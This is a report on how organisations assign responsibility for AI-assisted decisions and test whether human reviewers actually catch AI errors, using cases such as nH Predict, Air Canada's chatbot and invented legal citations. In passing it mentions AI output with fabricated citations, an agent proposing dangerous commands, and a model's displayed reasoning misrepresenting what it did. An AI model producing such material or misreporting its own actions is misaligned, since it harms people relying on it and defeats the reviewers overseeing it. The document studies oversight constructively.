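| Set the limits | The Technology Risk Management Team advises on controls and access; the AI Factory builds the guardrails | Risk manager, with the IT team |
| Review outputs | End users or subject specialists check accuracy, completeness and method, then approve | Loan officer |
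| Stop the system | Nobody named | Duty manager, with a deputy |
| Answer to the person affected | Nobody named | Complaints manager |

PwC's wider governance rules may fill the two gaps, and a tool that drafts internal reports has less need for someone to deal with the public. A lending system needs both roles from the first day. The duty manager must be able to switch the system off without asking the head of lending, whose results suffer when applications pile up. The complaints manager needs access to the file and the authority to have a wrong refusal corrected.

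### If a wrong figure reaches a client

Suppose a PwC consultant copies a market growth rate of 12% from one of these internal reports into advice for a client. The true rate is 1.2%, and the client has already invested based on that advice.

PwC tells its staff that AI-generated content is only a first draft, and the specialist who approved the report was supposed to check its accuracy. If she had the source in front of her and didn't look at it, she is at least partly responsible for the error. But the source may have been wrong, in which case whoever added it to the knowledge base could have prevented the error. If the agents began misplacing decimal points after a model update, the AI Factory should have noticed, because it monitors for model changes. The consultant also used an internal report for a purpose that the use case owner may never have approved.

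The partner in charge of the client's work should tell the client about the error and correct the advice without waiting for the firm to establish the cause. That partner has none of the four roles, which cover the tool only as far as the internal report. The firm also needs someone to find every other report containing the figure and to pause the tool if the fault could recur.

A responsibility table should cover later uses of an output as well as the first. At a bank, for example, a credit score approved for personal loans might later be used in a decision about someone's overdraft. The manager who wants to reuse the score should have to get the new use approved and name a person responsible for it.

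### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents in complex automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to a person who had limited control over the system. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone protects the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. This can happen unintentionally or deliberately.

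The loan officer with ninety files and two buttons is in this position. If she misses the parental leave, the bank can tell the applicant that an employee made a mistake, retrain the employee and leave the system and workload unchanged, so the next officer will probably make the same mistake.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. A loan officer who signed a refusal unread had a good deal of control if she had the file, enough time and the authority to grant the loan. To distinguish her from a reviewer who had little control, an investigator needs to know what she could see and do, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed. Organisations rarely volunteer this information, but a lawsuit can force them to produce it.

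### nH Predict and the people who reviewed its cases

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool for people in Medicare Advantage plans, which provide public Medicare benefits through private insurers. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny care.

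Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for the health news site STAT, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles. They reported that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict the patient's length of stay and discharge date.

UnitedHealth Group told the court in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the nH Predict tool doesn't decide coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are doctors with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. According to the company, only these doctors deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying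 on nH Predict.

On this account, the reviewers had competence and authority, but Ross and Herman's reporting raises doubts about whether they could use that authority safely. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* quotes their finding that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

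The Online News Association's *Denied by AI*, an award entry for the series, calls this an overall target, so it may have left room for individual exceptions, though not much. For stays that average 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she could keep one patient for an extra week only if others left early.

The company's account and the reported target could both be accurate. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's case, although they set the dates using their own clinical judgement. If the prediction affects when a case is reviewed, and coordinators have a reason not to extend the stay, the tool could shorten stays even if no doctor looked at its output.

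In June 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that 85-year-old Frances Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan (not UnitedHealth), stopped paying on the 17th day, when she couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Citing the estimate doesn't prove that the doctor relied on it.

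According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't establish the error rate across all denials.

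The US health department's inspector general found something similar for nursing home admissions in June 2024. In its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. This is a reason not to treat a doctor's sign-off as proof of a careful review, though it isn't evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for admission reviews in May 2023.

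The case is far from a verdict. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed two contract claims to proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In August 2026, the parties were arguing over whether the company could add a late defence concerning premiums (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). By late September, the company had filed a new answer, but the court had not certified a class, a step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

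The plaintiffs are suing the companies, not individual nurses or doctors, but UnitedHealth argues in its defence that its doctors made the decisions. That is fair if the doctors were free to disagree with the tool. If they or the coordinators risked their jobs by departing from its predictions, UnitedHealth is assigning responsibility to people who had limited control, as Elish describes.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce evidence that could show which of these possibilities is correct. This includes records on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and documents on how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict and whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code.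 The court did not rule on whether the tool determines coverage.

### The organisation answers first

Organisations have had little success in shifting responsibility to the AI itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

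The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The passenger had no way to know which part of the website to distrust. Because no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, there was no reviewer to blame, and responsibility fell directly on the company that had deployed the chatbot.

Having people between an AI model and the client did not keep errors out of a Deloitte Australia report. The Australian government paid the firm about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After the government published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay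 the final instalment of its fee.

This case resembles the example of the wrong figure. The firm answered to its client, as it should. But its own checks had failed, the department hadn't noticed either, and an outside reader caught what the reviewer should have caught. A refund doesn't show which check failed or whether the people responsible for that check had time to look up the references.

### Does personal liability make people check?

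Lawyers are a good test of whether personal liability makes people check AI outputs, because they answer to the court for what they file. They are also trained to look up cases, and can usually check that a case exists in a minute or two. If the threat of a penalty were enough, invented citations should be rare in court.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and drafted a filing that cited invented decisions. A colleague signed it after reading it for style, without looking up the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of 5,000 US dollars.

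Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed 509 decisions by early November 2025, and the total has grown since. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from the case over invented citations. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment worked as deterrents, there wouldn't be so many such cases to cite.

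The count doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out errors nobody noticed and the much larger number of filings in which someone did check. Not every decision led to a sanction, and many concern people who represented themselves and had no professional licence to lose. AI use has also grown, so the number of cases could rise even if a larger share of lawyers now check their citations. Liability may well have prevented many errors.

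Still, these cases show that liability isn't enough to make people check, even where checking is quick and the penalty is well known. A lawyer who believes the citations are real doesn't feel at risk. A loan officer who has seen a long run of correct recommendations will feel much the same, and her check takes longer, at twelve minutes. Threatening her with discipline for missed errors could also lead her to refuse doubtful applicants, because a bad loan can be traced to her more easily than a wrongful refusal.

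The bank should take responsibility towards the applicant, since it controls the staffing, the screen and the targets. It can still hold an officer responsible for what she controls, such as opening the documents and giving an honest reason. When she misses an error, the bank should first find out whether she had the means to catch it.

### Contracts with suppliers

Moffatt's case would probably have ended the same way if another company had built the chatbot. A contract can determine which company pays in the end, but it doesn't oblige the passenger or the loan applicant to pursue the supplier.

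IMDA advises organisations to clarify each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data. Outside products can be hard to observe, so IMDA recommends checking for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent, access keys with limited permissions, and logs of the tools and data the agent has used. If a product lacks these features, the organisation can keep sensitive data away from it or look for another product.

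For its lending system, the bank would want several further terms:

- notice before the supplier changes the model, with time to test the new version;
- access to the logs for as long as an applicant could bring a claim;
- help with investigating errors, within a set number of days;
- the right to suspend the system without paying a penalty;
- a contact who can act on faults outside office hours.

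A small bank that lacks the bargaining power to get all of these should rely less on the product, for example by using it to collect documents but not to recommend refusals. A promise of compensation is a poor substitute for logs, because without logs the bank may be unable to prove that the supplier's system caused the error.

### What a decision record must hold

A record is good enough if someone who wasn't there can use it to work out whether a competent officer in the same position should have caught the mistake. "Reviewed and approved, 10:17" isn't enough for that. The table shows what the bank would need to record for the applicant who had been on parental leave.

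| Item | Example entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer saw | Payslips, employer's letter, then the score and the notice about missing information | Whether she had the relevant evidence, and when |
| Version | The model, its instructions and the lending policy in use that day | Whether a change to the system caused the error |
| Time taken | Opened 10:04, decided 10:17; 14th file of the day | Whether she had time to read the file |
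| Reasons | "Back on full salary since November, after parental leave" | Whether she assessed this applicant |
| Options open | Grant, refuse or ask the applicant; no limit on overrides | Whether she could have decided otherwise |

The bank should save copies of the documents, because a link may later lead to a newer file. It should also save the AI's output, because the model's version number alone may not be enough to reproduce it. The supplier may have withdrawn that model, and a generative model can give different answers to the same input. If the AI is an agent, the bank should also record the data it retrieved and the tools it used, so that an investigator can find the step where it misread a payslip.

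The AI's written reasoning belongs in the record as an output, separate from the officer's own reasons. IMDA cautions that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An investigator who relied on it could reach a plausible but false account of the error.

The time between opening a case and deciding it is the easiest item to misread. Thirteen minutes could include a phone call about another case, and an experienced officer may need only two minutes for an obvious case. A very short time is more informative, because nobody can read six payslips and a letter in eight seconds.

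Organisations are most likely to leave out the last row of the table, because the information isn't in the lending software. The bank should keep dated copies of targets, bonus rules and warnings about too many overrides, since these all affect what an officer can realistically do. In the UnitedHealth case, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota considered changes in staff incentives and discipline directly relevant. The company says it began using nH Predict for these plans in July 2019, but the court ordered it to produce some records going back to 2017 because the plaintiffs are entitled to compare its practices before and after. The bank should likewise keep a record of how officers worked before it introduced the system.

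The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping system logs would be too short for a dispute like Frances Walter's. But the records contain personal data about applicants and staff, so the bank can't keep them all indefinitely. It could set a retention period that covers the time limits for complaints and claims, and restrict who can open the files. It should also tell officers how it will use the records of how long they keep each file open. If managers turn these times into a speed target, officers will adjust them, and the bank will lose its evidence of how long they spent reading.

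## Testing whether human oversight works in practice

A bank with good decision records can work out how a single refusal went wrong. To learn whether its loan officers usually catch such mistakes, it has to examine many decisions together. Lending software counts the decisions automatically, but someone has to establish the right answer for at least some of them.

### Five measures of oversight

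| Measure | What the bank counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The share of AI outputs that officers reject or change | Whether the overrides were right |
| Response time | How long officers spend on each file | What they did in that time |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | The share of planted mistakes that officers correct | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Agreement with a blind second review | How often a second officer, who hasn't seen the AI's output or the first decision, decides the same way | Errors that both officers make |
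| Outcomes of appeals | How often the bank reverses a decision after an applicant objects | Wrong decisions that nobody contests |

Override rates and response times are easy to collect. IMDA added both to the May 2026 version of Singapore's framework for AI agents. It treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and a short response time as a possible sign of automation bias or review fatigue. It also suggests using data analytics to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, because their oversight may be compromised.

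IMDA is right to call these only possible signs. The override rate also falls when the AI improves, and officers decide easy files quickly. Suppose seven of the bank's eight officers override 1% of recommendations and the eighth overrides 5%. She may be careless, or she may be the only one who reads the employers' letters. The bank can find out by having an experienced colleague review 20 of her overrides. It should do this before a manager mentions her override rate to her, because she may then start agreeing with the AI as often as everyone else.

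These indicators help the bank decide where to look. IMDA's list doesn't include a catch rate, which would require knowing which outputs were wrong.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong, and each team overrides 30. Each output is a decision to grant or refuse, so overriding a correct one creates a new mistake.

| | Team A | Team B |
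|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors corrected | 27 | 3 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 3 | 27 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 6 | 54 |

Without any review, 30 decisions would have been wrong, so Team B made the results worse. A team that overrode 30 outputs at random would correct about one error, which is not much worse than Team B's three. Yet a manager who knows the AI is wrong 3% of the time, and expects officers to override 3% of its outputs, would be satisfied with both teams.

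The override rate would become even less informative if the bank set a target for it, because an officer who is short of overrides at the end of the month could reach the target by reversing a few borderline decisions. The bank should watch for sudden changes in the rate. If it drops from 3% to 0.5% after a software update, the AI may have improved, or the new screen may have made the documents harder to find.

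### Measuring the catch rate

To measure the catch rate directly, the bank can plant known errors among the files and count how many the officers correct. Suppose they correct 30 out of 50, a catch rate of 60%. Fifty is a small sample, so the bank should also calculate a confidence interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of planted errors *n* and, for 95% confidence, *z* = 1.96:

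(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 30 out of 50, this gives a range of about 46% to 72%. The calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If some officers are much better than others and each officer reviews several planted files, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The earlier example of 1,000 flagged cases assumed an 80% catch rate, which left about 223 wrong decisions a month. At the measured rate of 60%, about 271 remain, with a range of about 240 to 305 across the whole interval. The 80% assumption was too optimistic, but review still leaves far fewer wrong decisions than the 400 the bank would have without it.

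With 200 planted errors and the same 60% catch rate, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. The bank therefore has to plant four times as many errors to halve the uncertainty. A test with 50 errors is also too small to rank staff. If eight officers share the errors, each sees about six, and the interval for an officer who catches four of six runs from 30% to 90%.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. The 30 catches might be 17 out of 20 misread figures, 8 out of 15 misapplied lending rules, and only 5 out of 15 cases like the parental leave application. That would suggest the officers are good at checking numbers but tend not to notice when context is missing. The bank would have to repeat the test to be sure of the pattern, but it would already have a reason to review how the screen shows gaps in the system's information.

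The test also needs files where the AI is known to be right. Otherwise, an officer who rejected every recommendation would score 100%. The bank should report both the catch rate and the share of correct recommendations that officers overturn.

The measured catch rate depends as much on which errors the bank plants as on the officers' skill. The bank can copy real errors from its random samples and successful appeals, but errors that nobody has found yet are probably harder to spot, so the measured rate is likely to be too high. Planting errors also makes them more common, and officers who keep finding errors may become unusually alert. Adding 50 errors to the flagged cases raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 24% to about 28%, but adding 50 to 1,000 unselected files raises it from 4% to about 9%.

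Someone outside the lending department should choose the files for the test. PwC warns that in too many organisations, the person overseeing the AI is also responsible for its outcomes being correct. A head of lending in that position could get a high catch rate by planting easy errors.

### Seeding live work safely

The safest way to run the test is to give officers old files in a separate session, because no applicant is at risk. However, the officers know they are being tested, so the test measures how well they catch errors when they are concentrating. To measure how well they do under a normal workload, the organisation can plant errors in their usual queue.

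Live seeding takes fairly little time. Reviewing 50 planted files at 12 minutes each takes ten hours. Over three months, that is just over three hours a month, compared with the 200 hours officers spend on flagged cases. Preparing the files takes longer. If each needs an hour of an experienced officer's time, the bank spends another 50 hours per test, although it can reuse some of the work.

The practice also involves deceiving staff. The bank should tell officers beforehand that test files will appear, roughly how many to expect and how it will use the results, but not which files are tests. It should agree not to use the results for pay or discipline, partly because they are too imprecise to judge individuals and partly because officers who fear penalties may override the AI too often.

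Telling officers about the tests may make them more careful and raise the catch rate. If so, a one-off test will overstate how well they usually review files. If the bank keeps planting errors, the extra care is a benefit, because officers also read the real files more closely. But they may also become suspicious of sound recommendations, which is another reason to keep counting the correct ones they overturn.

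The greatest danger is that a planted refusal reaches a real person. The bank should never attach a false recommendation to a live application and rely on someone to correct it later. It can instead do the following:

1. Build each test file from invented details, or from a closed application with the identifying details changed, and give it a number that belongs to no customer.
2. Use software outside the lending system to block letters, payments and credit searches for that number.
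3. Send any question the officer asks the applicant to the test team, which replies in the applicant's place.
4. Tell the officer that it was a test as soon as she decides, and show her the error.
5. Check each day that all completed test files have left the queue, and keep them out of the lending statistics and any data used to retrain the AI.

The bank should test the block on a harmless file before planting the first error. For an AI agent, the bank can insert a bad approval request and make sure the action can't run even if the officer approves it, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts.

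Seeding doesn't suit every decision. If officers interview applicants before closing their accounts, for example, the bank would need actors to produce a convincing test case. It would probably do better to have a second officer review real cases.

### Second reviews and appeals

A blind second review of a sample of real files covers errors nobody thought to plant, but the agreement rate can be misleadingly high.

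Suppose each officer's decisions differ from the AI's recommendations in 3% of cases. If those differences fell entirely at random, the two officers would still agree in about 94% of cases (0.97² + 0.03²). The statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the officers agree in 96% of cases, kappa is only about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is low because they often disagree on the few cases where at least one of them rejects the AI's answer.

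When two loan officers disagree, the bank has to find out who was right. An experienced third officer can review the file without knowing who made which decision. Repayment records help with loans that the bank granted, but the bank can't use them to identify wrongful refusals because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

Appeals provide some evidence of wrong decisions, but only about people who object. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 appeal and 12 win. The bank has reversed 60% of the refusals that were appealed, but only 1.2% of all refusals. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, the true share of wrong refusals could, on these figures alone, be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%, because nobody has checked the other 980. A blind review of 100 refusals chosen at random from those 980 would narrow this range far more than another year of appeals.

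### What the ICO found behind "decision support"

Outside checks can reveal problems an organisation hasn't looked for. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that voluntarily spoke to the UK regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported decision-making, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

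The employers had based their view on their procedures, which generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates by hand. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

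In the ICO's red, amber and green example, the manager could open every candidate's answers but only glanced at the red candidates. An overall override rate could easily hide this. Leaving amber aside, suppose she sees 40 green and 100 red candidates, and rejects 20 of the green and all of the red. She has overridden the tool in 20 of 140 cases, or 14%, which looks like active review, but her override rate is 50% for green candidates and zero for red.

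Rejecting all 100 red candidates doesn't prove that the manager rubber-stamped the decisions, because all of them might have been unsuitable. To find out, the employer could compare how long she spent on applications of each colour and ask a second recruiter to read 20 red applications with the scores hidden. If the second recruiter would have interviewed four of those candidates, the manager probably didn't read the applications closely enough.

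The ICO contrasts this manager with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, also has their CVs, and then makes the final decision. It counts the recruiter's involvement as meaningful. Both employers could have the same written policy, so an auditor who read only the policy couldn't tell them apart.

The ICO describes its work as "not an audit or investigation", and its chapter on human involvement doesn't state how many employers "most" refers to. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also differ from others. Even so, the finding is persuasive because the ICO compared what employers believed with evidence of what they did. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO ordered some employers to fix their practices, and 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

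A formal investigation can have much larger consequences. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the Dutch fine for automated driver suspensions at almost 2% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover. Uber has appealed.

### What businesses report about their own checks

The UK government's survey is more reassuring. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses by phone between February and May 2025. It asked the 700 that used AI how much human oversight they applied to the AI's outputs or decisions.

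| Reported oversight | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Significant input or checking | 67% |
| Some input or checking | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies, or don't know | 4% |

The top two rows add up to the widely quoted 84%. This figure is compatible with the ICO's findings because the survey covered every use of AI, and 85% of these businesses used it for language processing and text generation. Proofreading a blog post written by ChatGPT counts towards the 84%, but is much easier than deciding whether a low-scoring candidate deserves an interview. The wording "input or checking" may also include people who wrote a prompt and did little else.

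The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know what hiring managers do with candidates marked red. DSIT acknowledges that the survey can't capture AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge.

In 100 follow-up interviews with businesses, some of which didn't use AI, most of those asked about oversight said that someone always reviewed the AI's outputs. Usually, though, the reviewer was the person who had used the AI. Only a few businesses had a specific procedure, typically a checklist. One large business, which mainly used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks, said that no oversight was required.

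Surveys like this can show what managers believe, which policies exist and, if researchers repeat the same questions, how the answers change. Admissions of weak oversight, such as those from the 12% who reported little or no checking, are probably more reliable than claims of strong oversight, because few managers want to appear careless. But no survey of managers can measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because managers don't know about the errors their reviewers missed.

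How organisations describe their own systems also affects official estimates of how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" and infers that automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But the ICO's recruitment report found that employers often used this label wrongly, so the true figure could be a good deal higher than 1%. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO also cites, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

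### Surveys of AI agents and their sponsors

Surveys published in 2026 give very different impressions of how well organisations control AI agents and assistants, partly because their sponsors asked different questions.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SAP Engagement Cloud, which sells business software | More than 750 UK IT decision-makers | 79% said AI assistants had raised productivity without reducing human control |
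| Deloitte, which sells consulting | Companies in its *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey | 21% had a mature model for governing agents |
| PwC UK, which also sells consulting | Decision-makers surveyed by CIO.com | 7% had oversight consistently embedded |

SAP's figure comes from Salivio (2026), *UK firms embed AI in workflows but keep human control*. The statement combines two claims, so a respondent pleased with the productivity gain might agree without thinking much about control. Deloitte's figure comes from TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, which also reports that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. "Mature" is the respondents' own judgement, so a company that has never tested its reviewers could still choose it.

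The sponsors have different interests, since a software seller benefits if buyers believe that people remain in control, while a consultancy benefits if buyers believe they need help. All three results could still be accurate, because a manager can feel in control of an assistant while the rest of the company has no consistent way of supervising it. None of the results shows whether anyone stopped an agent from making a mistake. PwC's survey also found that many organisations review their human-in-the-loop controls quarterly or less often, so an agent could change several times between reviews.

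According to Legal 500, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026, which closes on 20 November. The responses will inform its statutory code on AI, but they will again mostly be organisations' own accounts. The ICO could learn more by asking organisations to submit results from tests of their reviewers.

### When employers decide if the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an example of a law that depends on an organisation's own account of its reviewers. According to Mayuga (2025), commissioner of the city department that enforces it, the law prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool that hasn't had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

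The law doesn't require human oversight, but whether it covers a tool depends on how much employers rely on the tool's output. Under the department's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this themselves, so two employers could score the same candidates with the same tool, and only the one that admits to giving the score the most weight would need an audit.

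For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence that they were complying with the law. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that their managers gave its scores too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer is breaking the law or is outside its scope, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

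The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and in US practice a figure below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination. An employer with a worse result could decide that the law didn't cover its tool, or withhold the audit and risk a penalty. The students did their work about five months after the law took effect, so more employers may have published audits since.

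DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 state audit of how well New York City enforced the law. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were violations, the department had caught at most about 6% of the violations.

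The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints would so have been poor evidence that employers were complying. According to DLA Piper, the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and found that officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

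The department agreed to most of the recommendations, which included interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. This would be an improvement because an inspector could ask a recruiter to open the last ten rejected applications and explain each decision. It wouldn't fully solve the problem of scope, since a recruiter may behave differently while an inspector is watching.

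The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reports that another state audit criticised the city for assessing risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. By April 2026, the city had only partially implemented recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023.

### Who publishes a catch rate?

Anthropic reports that 13.6% of testers approving an agent's actions blocked a dangerous command, but they were paid participants working outside their normal jobs. The New York audit provides a roughly comparable measure for officials doing their actual work, although it tested how well they checked employers' documents, not AI outputs. Tencent and Dayos don't report how often their reviewers catch problems.

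Companies have understandable reasons to keep the results of oversight tests private. A bank that admitted its reviewers caught 60% of planted errors would look worse than a competitor that had never run a test, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might quote the number in court. The bank could share the results with its regulator first, or publish them together with other banks.

Outsiders could interpret the figure only if the bank published how many errors it planted, who chose them, how many of each type the officers caught, and how often they overturned correct outputs. The bank should also state whether the officers were working at their normal pace, because a 90% catch rate in a quiet training session may not hold when an officer has ninety files to clear by the end of the day.
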